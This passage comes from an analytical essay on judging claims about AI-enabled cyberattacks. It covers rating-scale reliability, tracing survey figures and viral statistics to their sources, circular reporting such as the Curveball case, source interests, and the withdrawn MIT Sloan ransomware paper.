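| 2 | 0.498 | Fair |
| 3 | 0.608 | Good |
| 15 | 0.897 | Excellent |

Two people who separately mark a vendor's report against a checklist like this are likely to give it noticeably different marks. Averaging several raters' marks helps because one rater's harshness offsets another's leniency, but it doesn't correct a mistake that all the raters make.

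The checklist was part of the problem. Raters disagreed badly about one standard, which covered the use of charts and other visual material. Dropping it raised the agreement of three raters from 0.608 to 0.759, almost as much as doubling the number of raters. Raters also complained that the scheme rewarded including a feature more than doing it well. One pointed out that a report could get a "fair" for stating a probability with no explanation but lose marks for explaining it badly, which gives analysts a reason to explain less.

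Van Gelder (2019) noted in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* that the document describing the rating scale did not appear to be publicly available. Riehle quotes van Gelder's warning that raters, especially tired or bored ones, may look for superficial signs that a report meets the standards.

These results don't apply directly to ODNI. Its two graders mark each report separately, then talk until they agree, and a third person reviews the result. Marcoci and colleagues averaged the scores without discussion, so they could not say whether talking would have helped. Professional assessors might also be more consistent than essay markers. But real intelligence problems are messier than invented ones that come with all the necessary information, so agreement could just as well be lower.

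### What the experiments did not measure

Nearly all of this research measures agreement between graders and instructors, between different readers, or between a person's first and second answers. None of these experiments checked whether reports with good grades turned out to be true more often than those with bad ones. Baker and Mace compared officers' answers with a model answer. Samet and Kelly's team used hypothetical information, which could not turn out true or false. Marcoci and colleagues say they did not test whether a high score means good reasoning or a correct conclusion.

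ODNI's own grading doesn't fill this gap. Riehle, who spent a career in American intelligence, explains that the graders leave out the standard on accurate judgements because accuracy is so hard to determine.

In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 assessments of communist intentions that it had made since 1947. It classed 25 as proved correct, three as incorrect and eight as "not yet proved incorrect". The committee had completely missed both the Berlin blockade and North Korea's attack on the South, but a count of correct assessments leaves out events that nobody assessed. The committee also admitted that it had worded some judgements vaguely enough to leave itself a wide margin of error.

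Checking grades on AI threat claims would raise the same problems. A forecast that AI agents will "increasingly" run attacks is almost impossible to prove wrong, and a claim about one intruder's methods may never be confirmed or refuted. Evaluators could still collect the claims that later evidence did settle and see whether those graded B2 had proved true more often than those graded C3.

### The case for keeping the scales

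Samet's officers disagreed about how likely a C3 report was to be true, but they agreed fairly well on where it ranked. The average correlation between two officers' orderings of the 25 grades was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical orderings. Meeland and Rhyne had found in 1967 that people who collected, analysed and used intelligence agreed about as strongly on the relative confidence that different grades deserved. A ranking is enough for a security team that has 50 reports and time to read ten, because the team only needs to know which to read first.

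The figure of 0.89 somewhat overstates how well the scales work, because much of the order is built in. The 25 grades form 300 pairs, and in 200 of them one grade is at least as good as the other on both scales, as A1 is compared with B2. But Samet's officers agreed much more closely than the built-in order requires. An officer who ranked strictly by number, using the letter only to break ties, would have a correlation of just 0.38 with one who did the opposite.

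The experiments also lacked a comparison with ungraded reports. Readers' estimates for a C ranged from 40% to 80%, but they might have ranged from 10% to 95% for the same report with no grade. The scales could therefore communicate poorly and still be better than no grade at all.

Samet preferred to replace the two scales with a single number, the probability that the report is true. More than half of the officers liked the idea of a single scale. A probability would stop readers from interpreting "possibly true" in different ways, since 70% means much the same to everyone who understands probability. It would not help graders judge whether the right figure was 70% or 40%, and Samet expected "formidable problems" in getting them to assign figures that matched events. A single number also hides the reasons for doubt. A 50% could mean a dependable company with weak evidence or an unknown one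 with a plausible story, and a reader would want to follow up the two differently. A separate record of each source's reliability would preserve much of the letter's purpose, and Samet thought it would help manage the collection of information and supply a best estimate when only the source is known.

A service that records its grades can check them later. The 1968 field study, which revealed graders' tendency to choose B2, was possible only because the army staff had recorded their grades.

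## Tracing a claim and counting its independent sources

A grade applies to one claim from one source. But most people who have to act on a claim about AI attacks encounter it in a headline, a slide or a minister's speech, where the wording may have changed and the source may be missing. Before grading, a grader should find the first source, meaning the person or body that made the observation, and copy its exact words. The grader should then list what changed before the claim reached the reader. Even small changes can alter the meaning, as when a share of victims becomes a share of attacks, or "after" becomes "because of".

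### The 84% claim

The CBS News headline links AI to 84% of ransomware attacks, but the story's first sentence gives 84% as the share of surveyed victims whose attacks involved AI. The story cites the 2026 Ransomware Risk Report, an annual survey by Semperis, which sells tools that protect and restore the systems controlling who can log in to a network.

The headline's change from victims to attacks came from the vendor. The vendor's page presenting the survey, Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report*, already gives the figure as "84% of attacks". The article's first sentence was worded more carefully than the headline or that page.

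The share of victims that encountered AI can differ from the share of attacks that featured it, because some victims are attacked more than once. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families*, 69% of the organisations had suffered several successful attacks within a year. Suppose, for simplicity, that 69 out of 100 victims suffered three attacks each and the other 31 suffered one, which makes 238 attacks. If 84 of the victims encountered AI at least once, it could have featured in as few as 84 attacks, or 35%. It could have featured in as many as 222, or 93%, if the 84 included all the repeat victims and every attack on the 84 featured AI. A survey can avoid this problem by asking each victim about one particular attack.

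Other figures from the survey change in the same way. Semperis reports threats against employees' family or friends in 37% of attacks, while Pogorelec reports them at 37% of organisations. The 69% also has two versions, since Semperis describes those respondents as "targeted" several times, and a gang can target a company without getting in.

The phrase "weaponized AI in some way" may also cover attacks on the victims' own AI. Semperis reports that 40% of respondents were victims of an AI-based ransomware attack, and that 44% of victims said attackers had exploited the victim's own AI agents or systems. These add up to the headline figure of 84%, though Semperis doesn't say it calculated the figure that way. If it did, more than half of the 84% concerns attacks on the victims' AI, which attackers can carry out without using AI themselves.

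Adding the 40% and the 44% would be correct only if nobody reported both, as would be the case if the question allowed a single answer. If respondents could choose both, the share choosing at least one could be anywhere from 44% to 84%. The 40% is mainly relevant to a company worried about criminals with AI tools, and the 44% to a company worried about its own AI agents.

Pogorelec reports that the survey covered 1,200 IT and security professionals, all at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack. *Ransomware gangs threaten Australian executives & families* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes them as cybersecurity executives at organisations hit in the past 12 months. The difference could matter because an executive may know less about an intrusion than the technician who cleaned it up. On either description, the sample leaves out organisations that fought off every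 attack, so the 84% figure doesn't cover attacks on them.

Semperis' page gives the results without the question wording or the sample size. The wording matters because respondents might guess if asked "Did the attackers use AI?", whereas "Did your investigation find evidence of AI?" would probably get fewer positive answers, because AI seldom leaves a trace in a victim's network. *79 percent ransomware attacks originate from compromised identities* (2026), an announcement by another vendor, Sophos, describes its survey sample in one paragraph. The research firm Vanson Bourne interviewed 2,158 IT and security decision-makers in 17 countries in the first quarter of 2026. All worked at organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees that ransomware had hit in the previous year. Readers can use these details to work out whom the answers describe, though not whether the answers are right.

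The 84% also comes with a claim of growth, since Semperis (2026) announced the survey under a headline about "Increases in AI-Driven Attacks". Showing an increase requires an earlier figure, and the company's page gives none for AI. It does give earlier figures for ransom payments, which 59% of organisations made, down from 69% the year before and 78% in 2024. A comparison would also require similar questions and samples in both years. Semperis' *2025 ransomware study reveals relentless cyberattacks global organizations* (2025) describes the previous edition, which covered nearly 1,500 organisations.

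After tracing, the claim to grade is roughly that 84% of 1,200 IT and security professionals, all at organisations that had suffered a ransomware attack, reported that AI was involved in some way, possibly including attacks on their own AI. This is less striking than the headline but still substantial, and nothing found in the tracing shows it to be false. Even the 40% figure would mean that the problem is very common.

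### The "Rand Group" figure

On 17 November 2026 an account called Wall St. Engine posted on X that "Rand Group" estimated annualised cyber incidents had nearly tripled in six months, from 3,500 to almost 10,000. The account described the rise as "following" the launches of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. 24/7 Wall St. then repeated the figure in *Cyber incidents nearly tripled in six months as AI tools spread* (2026), which lists the post as its only source.

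Neither the post nor the article explains who Rand Group is. A Houston consultancy that installs accounting and management software goes by that name. Many readers will think instead of RAND, the American research institute, which doesn't normally call itself Rand Group. The estimate might come from either of them or from somebody else, so a grader who assumes it came from the institute may trust it more than they should.

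It is also unclear which incidents Rand Group counted. Verizon analysed more than 22,000 security incidents for its 2025 breach report alone, so 10,000 a year must be only some of the world's incidents, perhaps those that reached the news or a particular database. Such a count can rise because more victims report incidents or because someone searches more thoroughly.

The figures are also annualised, which means that someone measured a shorter period and scaled the result up to a year. If the period was a month, the figures represent about 290 and 830 actual incidents, and a single mass attack on a popular program could account for much of the difference.

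This evidence doesn't show that the two launches caused the rise in incidents. The post reports only that the rise followed the launches, but 24/7 Wall St. described a rise that the firm "ties directly to" the launches, which is a causal claim. Supporting that claim would require at least some sign that attackers had used these models and a record of whether incidents were already rising before the launches. The NCSC attributed cheaper attacks partly to open models, and neither of these models is open. It also mentioned illegal resellers of access to commercial models, so the two launches could have contributed, but a before-and-after count can't show by how much.

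The article also took a claim about banks from an unrelated post. Wall St. Engine had attached its text to a post in which Mohamed Oueida promoted banking software and complained that old systems hold AI back. 24/7 Wall St. credits Oueida with a point about AI-powered defences and attackers, though the post as reproduced mentions neither. The article calls banks "the exposed end" of the rise in incidents, but nothing attributed to Rand Group concerns banks.

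This claim is an F6 on the Admiralty Code until someone identifies its source and the count behind it. Incidents may still have risen steeply. The NCSC's warning of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks supports an increase, but not the tripling or its stated cause.

### Quorum Cyber's 90%

Security Boulevard's February 2026 article *AI and RaaS Alter Threat Landscape, New Ransomware Groups Grow by 30%* reports that state-backed attackers are automating "as many as 90% of an intrusion". It attributes the figure to new research by the vendor Quorum Cyber and names no underlying case.

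The figure probably comes from a single spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work in that campaign. The date, the kind of attacker and the top of the range all match. Quorum Cyber's staff also knew of such a case, since Jack Alexander's article for ISACA describes one. This is an inference, so a grader whose decision depends on it should ask Quorum Cyber for its source.

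If the inference is right, a claim about one campaign became a claim about "nation-state actors" in general, and a lab's estimate from its own logs became a vendor's research finding. The words "as many as" are still fairly accurate, because one case is enough to establish a maximum. But one case cannot show what state-backed attackers usually do, which a reader planning defences would want to know.

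The article also quotes Dave Gerry, chief executive of the security company Bugcrowd, who agrees that criminals and states are using AI to speed up their attacks. In the quotation, Gerry doesn't mention the 90% figure or describe any attack that Bugcrowd observed, so he isn't a second source for the figure, though readers could easily take him as one.

### What a second report adds

An official preparing a briefing might have Anthropic's disclosure, Quorum Cyber's research and the Security Boulevard article. If all three rest on the same campaign, the official has only one observation. Counting it as several because it returns through different channels is called circular reporting.

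The likelihood ratio gives a way to measure the damage. As before, a first report with a ratio of 4 takes a claim from 20% to 50%. A second report with the same ratio, based on separate evidence, multiplies the odds again:

1/4 × 4 × 4 = 4

Odds of 4 to 1 are a chance of 80%. Now suppose that the second report's author simply copied the first. The copy was just as likely to appear whether the claim was true or false, so once the grader has counted the first report, the copy has a ratio of 1:

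1/4 × 4 × 1 = 1

The chance stays at 50%. The grader needs to ask how much more likely the second report is if the claim is true than if it is false, *given that the first report already exists*. Two reports can therefore be partly independent. In the invented Tallow case, a second company might re-examine the hospital logs that led Tallow to blame an AI agent. Its analysts could catch Tallow's mistakes in interpreting the logs, but any gap or error in the logs themselves would affect both analyses.

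| Second report | Illustrative ratio | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the first | 1 | 50% |
| Separate analysis of the same logs | 2 | 67% |
| Separate evidence, equally good | 4 | 80% |

Counting copies of one source as independent reports can greatly inflate confidence in a claim. The Semperis survey reached the public through the company's press release, CBS News, IT Brief and Help Net Security, all within a week. If a reader started at a probability of 20% and treated the four as independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, the odds would be 64 to 1, or about 98%. The correct probability would be 50%, because all four rest on the same 1,200 respondents and count as one report.

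Shared numbers, especially odd or very precise ones, are a good sign of copying, and shared mistakes are a better one. Publication dates show which report could have drawn on which. A later report is more likely to be independent if it contains something the first one lacks, such as new server addresses or a different victim, and if its author could have written it without the first. Two sources can also make the same mistake without either copying the other. If two vendors use the same software to recognise AI-written emails, and the software mistakes fluent human writing for AI writing, both will overcount those emails.

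The second report must also be about the same claim. In November 2026 Baciu, in *3AM Hits European Schools*, described an attack on schools that the vendor Bitdefender had investigated, in which a human operator did some parts and an AI agent did others. This evidence is independent of the Semperis survey, but it doesn't confirm the 84% figure, because a single case is very weak evidence of how common AI is in ransomware. Baciu calls this the first case of its kind that the team had investigated, but that doesn't count against the survey either, because a hybrid attack run partly by an agent is a much narrower category than one involving AI "in some way".

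Graders can also make the opposite mistake of treating two independent reports as copies. They then stop at 50% when they should be at 80%, and may dismiss a sound warning. A government agency that repeats a lab's claim may also have intercepted messages that support it. The agency can often tell outsiders whether it has separate evidence without revealing what that evidence is, so it is worth asking.

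### Curveball

American intelligence agencies made this error before the invasion of Iraq, with serious consequences. The presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, described the error in its 2005 report.

Curveball was the codename of an Iraqi chemical engineer who had gone to Germany and claimed that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. German intelligence questioned him and passed the results to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The CIA could not question him itself until March 2004, a year after the invasion of Iraq.

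All hundred reports came from one man's account. If he was lying about the laboratories, each new detail was likely to be false too, so the later reports added much less evidence than reports from independent sources would have. The commission also criticised the daily briefings for senior officials, where repetition made a handful of sources seem like many.

The agencies had other sources, which made the case look stronger. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that four people had described the mobile laboratories. One was an Iraqi major whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had judged a fabricator in May 2002. The agency had issued a warning but had not withdrawn his reporting, and analysts kept using it. Another source took back his account in October 2003. The commission concluded that Curveball had supplied virtually all the intelligence on the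 mobile laboratories and had made it up.

The Curveball case was only partly one of circular reporting. The other three sources were not simply repeating him, and a careful count might still have reached four. But such a count would not show that one of the four had already failed a check, or that most of the detail came from a man the CIA had never met. A grader of AI claims therefore needs to look for corrections and withdrawals as well as further reports. A vendor may quietly revise a figure that others continue to quote, and a grader who finds the quotations first will have no reason to doubt the figure.

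### When a second vendor is silent

A claim may be weaker if no second vendor confirms it. How much weaker depends on how often a second vendor would have seen the same thing if it was real. When a well-known vendor reports a campaign run by AI agents and its competitors publish nothing, their silence counts for little if they were unlikely to have seen the campaign.

In *A different cup of TI?* (USENIX Security 2020), Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues compared the indicators of compromise in two leading vendors' paid threat intelligence. They found almost no overlap between the two vendors' indicators, or between either vendor's and those in four large free collections.

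The team also looked at 22 groups that both vendors tracked, in case the vendors had been watching different attackers. The average overlap for these groups was still only 2.5% to 4.0%. When an indicator appeared in both feeds, the second vendor listed it an average of about a month after the first.

Suppose a vendor links a server to a criminal group, and a grader thinks there is a 50% chance the link is real. Suppose also that a second vendor would list the server in 4% of the cases where the link is real and never where it is false. If the second vendor doesn't list the server, the likelihood ratio is 0.96, and the chance falls from 50% to 49%. It should fall even less in the first few weeks, because the second vendor may not have had time to list the server.

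These results predate the current wave of AI-enabled attacks and cover only two companies. They also concern indicators, which are small details. Two vendors could list entirely different servers and still agree that a group exists, as these two agreed about all 22 groups. A vendor's silence about a large campaign affecting thousands of customers would therefore be more significant than its silence about one server. But many AI claims rest on a detail that only one company could see, such as an attacker's files left on a single customer's machine. For those claims, the 2020 result is a reasonable guide.

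If two vendors rarely list the same indicators, a match can be strong evidence that both have found something real. It can also mean that one took the indicator from the other, and a month between the two listings is long enough for that. The grader should ask the second vendor where it saw the indicator before counting the match as independent confirmation.

If a second source looks in the right place and finds nothing, that is strong evidence against the claim. Suppose a vendor claims an intruder used a particular lab's model through an account with that lab, and the lab searches its logs and finds no such account. If the search would find the account in 80% of cases where the claim is true, and finds nothing whenever it is false, the empty result has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 and lowers the claim's probability from 50% to about 17%. If the lab had published nothing, the grader would not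 know whether anyone had searched, and should lower the probability much less.

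## Weighing the source's interests

Once a grader has found the first source of a claim, it helps to ask what that source gains if people believe the claim. Vendors sell protection against the attacks they describe, labs sell the models, and people who debunk both can build reputations by doing so. A conflict of interest doesn't make a claim false, and almost everyone who publishes on AI-enabled attacks has one, so discarding every interested source would leave very few to use.

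### How accurate figures can mislead

A company can mislead its readers without publishing a false number. Suppose a fictional company, Tallow Security, sells a product that detects AI agents and investigated 200 breaches last year. In 12 of them, its analysts saw an AI agent operating inside the network. In 74, they found some sign of AI, such as a phishing email that read as if a chatbot had written it. In 130, the attackers belonged to gangs that someone had once reported as using AI. Tallow can therefore say that 6%, 37% or 65% of the attacks involved AI, and each figure is accurate under some definition.

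The company can also choose which periods to compare. If the 74 cases were split 20, 12, 18 and 24 across the four quarters of the year, AI-related attacks in the last quarter were double those in the second, but only a fifth higher than in the first. The marketing department could then put "AI attacks double" in the headline without making anything up.

Tallow also chose AI as its subject. Its files might show that stolen passwords caused far more breaches, but it sells no product to prevent those. If the AI cases had fallen, it might have published on another subject. Suppose ten vendors look for a rise in AI cases in their own data, three find one, and only those three publish. Readers will see three companies agree, each with separate evidence, and will not know that the other seven found no rise.

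### The MIT Sloan and Safe Security paper

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) attributed 80.83% of 2,811 ransomware incidents to attackers who use AI. Michael Siegel directs Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research group at MIT's business school, and Sander Zeijlemaker is an affiliate of the group. Their co-authors, Vidit Baxi and Sharavanan Raajah, worked for Safe Security, which Baxi co-founded. Safe Security's *About Us* page advertises software that uses AI agents to measure and manage a company's cyber risk. The paper ends by recommending AI-based defences, including automated risk measurement, and its footnote on that point cites Safe Security's own blog.

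Siegel and colleagues counted incidents by gang, labelled eight gangs as AI users and attributed every attack by those eight to AI. The paper does not describe checking individual attacks for signs of AI. The table shows the ten gangs whose incidents make up the total, with the source the paper cites for each of the eight it labelled as AI users.

| Gang | Incidents in 2024 | Source cited for the gang |
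|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | US government advisory |
| Akira | 314 | A website's forecast of AI attacks in 2025 |
| BlackBasta | 189 | US government advisory |
| ALPHV (BlackCat) | 155 | US government advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | A vendor's account of detecting the gang |
| DragonForce | 84 | A vendor's page on one attack |
| FunkSec | 74 | A vendor's research on the gang's alleged use of AI |
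| Play | 340 | Not among the eight |
| Medusa | 199 | Not among the eight |

The first eight gangs account for 2,272 of the 2,811 "recorded" incidents, or 80.83%. The paper gives 2,811 as the total for 2023 and 2024, but it is exactly the number of 2024 incidents for the ten gangs the paper lists. Attacks by every other gang are missing, so the percentage can't describe ransomware in general. The paper's table also puts all ten gangs under the heading "AI Associated" threat actors, which would make the share 100%.

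The evidence for the labels is thin too. Three quarters of the supposedly AI-driven incidents (1,707 of 2,272) belong to the four gangs for which the paper cites advisories from the US agency CISA. For LockBit, the largest gang, it cites CISA's *Understanding Ransomware Threat Actors* (2023). That advisory lists nearly 40 freeware and open-source tools that LockBit's affiliates had repurposed, such as the file compressor 7-Zip and the remote-access program AnyDesk, none of which is an AI tool. The latest activity it records was in May 2023, so it couldn't have shown what LockBit did in 2024.

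Judging by the titles, only the source for FunkSec concerns AI that a gang had already used. FunkSec accounts for 74 incidents, or 2.6% of the total. Siegel and colleagues cite a public list of attackers said to use AI to support a longer table of 29 groups, so they may have had other grounds for some labels. They give no rule for deciding who belonged on the list.

The wording became stronger as people repeated the figure. The body of the paper attributes the incidents to "threat actors utilizing AI", while its title calls the attacks "AI-Driven". Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan wrote in *Newsletter #59* (2025) that 80% of ransomware attacks "are now powered by AI". TechRadar then published an article headlined *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* (2025), in which the 20% consists only of Play and Medusa.

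### The objections and the withdrawal

Later in 2025 two well-known security researchers attacked the paper. Kevin Beaumont called its findings "almost complete nonsense", as TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reports, and objected that it described almost every major ransomware group as using AI without any evidence. Marcus Hutchins, who halted the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017, complained that the definition took in any gang known to use AI "for anything in any capacity", and that the authors never explained how they had established even that. (The paper gives WannaCry as an example of an AI-powered attack.)

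Anyone who opens the paper can confirm most of this. Some of the other objections are weaker. Hutchins pointed out that several of the gangs had died out before 2023, one of them before the first GPT model existed. The paper presents old ransomware such as Maze as AI-powered, which casts doubt on what its authors meant by AI, but Maze is only an illustration and is not in the count. Beaumont and Hutchins also stated that gangs they monitor did not use AI, which is much harder to confirm because outsiders can seldom see whether an attacker used it. TechRadar added that Google's AI search assistant had rejected the figure, but that tool summarises web pages, which by then may have included the critics' own posts.

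Another complaint was about money. Techzine reported that Safe Security was funding the collaboration and that two MIT professors sat on the company's board. The second claim needs correcting, at least for Siegel, a research scientist who was listed on Safe Security's *Technical Advisory Board* page in September 2025. An adviser doesn't run a company as a director does, but still has a tie to it. The paper names Safe Security as the employer of two authors but lists only MIT posts for Siegel. If Siegel was already an adviser in April, the paper should have disclosed the role.

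MIT Sloan took the paper down and left a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel told reporters that the main points were that AI use in ransomware attacks was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare now. That position is reasonable, but it fits poorly as a summary of the paper, which had already published a measurement to two decimal places.

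No revised version appears to have followed. MIT Sloan removed all mention of the paper from its article on the research, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*. In May 2026, the article's editor's note still described the paper as being updated. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #61* (2025), which covers the last quarter of 2025, mentions neither the paper nor a revision. Safe Security does not seem to have replied publicly. TechRadar reported the withdrawal but did not correct its earlier story, as Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* points out.

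Every error described here made the threat look larger, which suited Safe Security, a company selling AI defences, so readers had good reason to check the figure before repeating it. This doesn't prove that the company's interest caused the errors, because researchers with no sponsor also choose bad definitions and add up the wrong column.

### How much bias to expect

*A tale of two cybers* (2021), by Lennart Maschmeyer, Ronald Deibert and Jon Lindsay, examines how far commercial interests distort threat reporting. It draws on public threat reports from companies and independent research centres, and on three case studies of the reporting on operations against civil society. In their reporting, companies favoured sophisticated attacks on prominent victims and neglected attacks on civil society groups, which can't afford expensive protection. Companies look at only some threats, and then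 publish on only some of those.

Every one of those company reports could be accurate, but it would be a mistake to treat them together as a picture of all attacks. Vendors' reports on AI-enabled attacks probably give too much weight to intrusions into large companies and too little to cloned-voice calls to pensioners or fake messages to dissidents. A vendor's interests can therefore lead it to understate a danger as well as exaggerate one, depending on who the victims are.

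Deibert also has a stake in this conclusion because he directs the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research centre that investigates attacks on civil society. But the study is about public reports, so a sceptic can collect them and repeat the count.

Medical researchers have measured the effect of sponsorship more precisely. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Studies sponsored by the maker of a drug or device reported favourable results on effectiveness 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often. The standard checks for bias did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did better than the rest on one of these checks, which is whether patients and doctors were kept from knowing who received which treatment.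 The bias may come from choices that the checks don't cover, such as comparing a new drug with a weak competitor.

It is possible to estimate roughly what a bias of this size would do to a grade. Take again the report with a likelihood ratio of 4 (80% if the claim is true, 20% if it is false). Suppose the source's interest makes the report 1.27 times as likely when the claim is false, and no more likely when it is true. The 20% becomes 25.4%, and the ratio falls:

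80 / 25.4 ≈ 3.1

A claim that started at 20% would then reach 44% instead of 50%. These figures are only illustrative, because the review compared sponsored studies with others without sorting their results into true and false. Vendors may also be more biased than drug companies, which often have to register their trials in advance and show the results to a regulator. Vendors don't have to announce what they will count before they look at the data. Still, the bias would have to be several times larger before an interested source's claims provided no evidence.

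### What labs gain from alarm and from silence

With a vendor it is usually clear which result would be good for business. A lab's interests conflict.

A lab can benefit from an alarming report about its own model. If the model can find its way through a bank's network, customers may conclude that it can also handle their software. Reporting that it caught and banned the attackers makes the lab look vigilant. The report also supports the case for regulation, which might burden smaller competitors, or developers of downloadable models, more than a large lab that already has a safety team. Some labs now also sell tools for defence, and alarm about attacks may increase demand for them.

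The same lab has reasons to keep quiet. A victim's lawyers could quote its report in court, and a regulator could ask why the safeguards failed. A detailed report also reminds customers that staff can read what they type. If the lab is about to go public, a vivid account of a robbery carried out with its model could lower its share price. The lab must describe its risks to investors when it lists, but such descriptions are often general and protect the company from later claims that it hid something, so they are a poor guide to how worried its managers are.

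Together, these interests should lead a lab to publish more about the misuse it stopped than the misuse it missed. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts, all of which had been caught and banned. A lab's admission that an attacker used its model for months before anyone noticed deserves more weight than another report of a quick ban.

A warning can also serve several interests at once. On 27 August 2026, more than 100 signatories, including the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, published an open letter on AI and cyberattacks. According to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026), they warned that attackers might soon use AI against institutions ranging from hospitals to technology firms, and that there was a "limited window" to strengthen defences.

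Companies can benefit from warning of harm from their own products, even though this seems to go against their interest, because the warning also suggests to customers that the products are powerful. Google and Microsoft also sell security services to people worried by such warnings. A text with 100 signatures is not 100 independent reports. Nobody could disprove a forecast of a "limited window" that gives no end date.

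But it would have been a mistake to dismiss the letter for these reasons. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported began within weeks of the letter's publication. Those attackers had gained no new capability, so the rise supports the letter's warning about timing more than its warning about sophisticated attacks.

### The interests of critics

People who dismiss threat claims have interests too. Debunking attracts an audience, especially if the target is a prominent institution such as MIT. Vendors of conventional protection benefit if customers think AI changes little, and developers of open models benefit if governments think misuse is rare.

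A critic may also have a past prediction to defend. In a passage quoted by Pixel Envy, Beaumont drew on experience of responding to attacks to argue that intruders still got in by the usual routes, such as stolen credentials and unpatched devices, and added that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". That may have been a fair description of 2025, but by July 2026 researchers had documented a ransomware operation carried out entirely by a language model. Like a vendor with a reason to find the wave of AI attacks it predicted, anyone who has publicly called a threat imaginary has a reason to set a high bar for later evidence of it.

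The grader should treat both sides alike. The critics' interests don't weaken their complaint that the MIT paper gives no method, because anyone can check it by reading the paper. But their claims that particular gangs did not use AI rest on private monitoring, so the grader should treat those claims as cautiously as a vendor's claims that the gangs did.

### Using an interest in a grade

A source's interest should lower the weight of statements that outsiders can't check, but hardly affect those they can, because an interest makes a false report more likely unless somebody could expose it. Tallow's claim that an AI agent robbed the hospital depends on Tallow's own reading of private logs. If wanting to sell its detector doubles the chance that Tallow would make the claim when it is false, from 20% to 40%, the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 2. A claim that started with a 20% probability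 then rises only to 33%.

Tallow's motives matter less when it publishes an indicator of compromise, such as the address of the server that received the stolen records. Tallow would risk embarrassment by inventing one, and once another company has found the address in its own logs, Tallow's motives no longer matter. But this protection depends on someone checking. Anyone could have added up the columns in the MIT paper, yet the figure still circulated for months. A grader should check a claim, or find out who has, before treating it as more reliable because it can be checked.

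A statement against the source's interest, by contrast, gains weight because the source would rarely make it if it were false. American courts use the same idea when they admit certain second-hand statements that a reasonable person would have made only if they were true. Suppose Tallow withdraws its claim about the hospital, saying it has found an ordinary script that did the copying. If the script was responsible, there might be a 30% chance that Tallow would say so. If an AI agent was responsible, the chance might be 2%. That ratio of 15 would raise the probability of the ordinary-script explanation from 20% to 79%.

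It can be hard to tell whether a claim serves its source's interests. Sophos analysts doubted that AI-written malware had beaten nearly every security product. Their doubt made their story less dramatic, which looks like a statement against interest, but it also helped Sophos, which sells security products. An admission against interest protects only against slanting, not mistakes, so a company that honestly reports finding no AI may still have missed it.

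When the evidence is open, rejecting a claim because of its source's interests is an ad hominem argument, which attacks the speaker instead of the claim. The 80.83% figure fails because of what it counts, and it would fail equally if a charity had published it. Safe Security's involvement was a good reason to check the table, but not to conclude that it was wrong. When readers have only the source's word, however, the source's honesty and competence are part of the evidence, so it is fair to consider its interests.

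The objection is right that anyone can invent an interest to explain away an unwelcome report. A grader who dismisses a lab's reports of misuse as advertising, and its reports of no misuse as concealment, will learn nothing from the lab whatever it publishes. One safeguard is to write down, before reading the findings, which result the source would prefer and how strongly. If the answer is unclear, as it often will be with labs, the source's interest is not a reason to raise or lower the grade.

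Bias in favour of a claim can lower a report's likelihood ratio to 1 but no further, so even a worthless report isn't evidence against the claim. Discarding the MIT paper, for example, leaves the share of ransomware attacks that involved AI in 2024 unknown, but doesn't show that it was small.

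## Testing how a statistic was made

Vendors produce most of their figures on AI-enabled attacks by asking victims, counting what their own products detect, or counting the names that ransomware gangs publish. Each method has typical errors, which a company can make without wanting to exaggerate.

### Asking victims about AI

The email security company Proofpoint surveyed security staff about ransomware in 2026. Its main finding on AI, published in the *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026), was that 65% of victims "confirmed" that AI had made the attack more effective. Proofpoint also called evidence of AI involvement "the norm, not the exception", according to Palmer's *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (2026).

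The sample was 953 security staff in 12 countries, according to a Japanese news report, クラウド Watch's *日本企業の7割がランサムウェア感染の経験あり、支払っても約4割が追加要求に直面* (2026). The 65% is a share of only those whose organisations had suffered a ransomware attack, and their number isn't in Proofpoint's summary. About 70% of Japanese companies had suffered one, according to the article's headline. If the rate was similar in the other countries, the 65% is based on about 670 respondents, and chance alone could have moved it by about four percentage points either way.

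The question could cause a much larger error than that. To answer it correctly, a victim has to know that the attackers used AI, which seldom leaves a trace, and that the attack would have been less successful without it. Nobody reran the attack without AI to find out. "Confirmed" suggests that someone checked, but the respondents only gave their opinion.

Respondents may have inferred that AI was used from how convincing the attack was. When Proofpoint asked why the attack had got past their defences, 40% said the lure looked so legitimate that the employee suspected nothing. Many people now associate fluent, well-designed emails with AI, but competent criminals wrote convincing emails before chatbots existed, and anyone can copy a real invoice.

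A simple formula shows how much this could matter:

share reporting AI = (share with AI × recognition rate) + (share without AI × false suspicion rate)

Suppose, for illustration, that attackers used AI in 10% of attacks, and that victims recognised it in 90% of those and wrongly suspected it in 60% of the other attacks.

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.09 + 0.54 = 0.63

So 63% of victims would report AI, although only 10% had encountered it. Of every 63 victims who reported it, 54 would be wrong, because attacks without AI are nine times as common as attacks with it.

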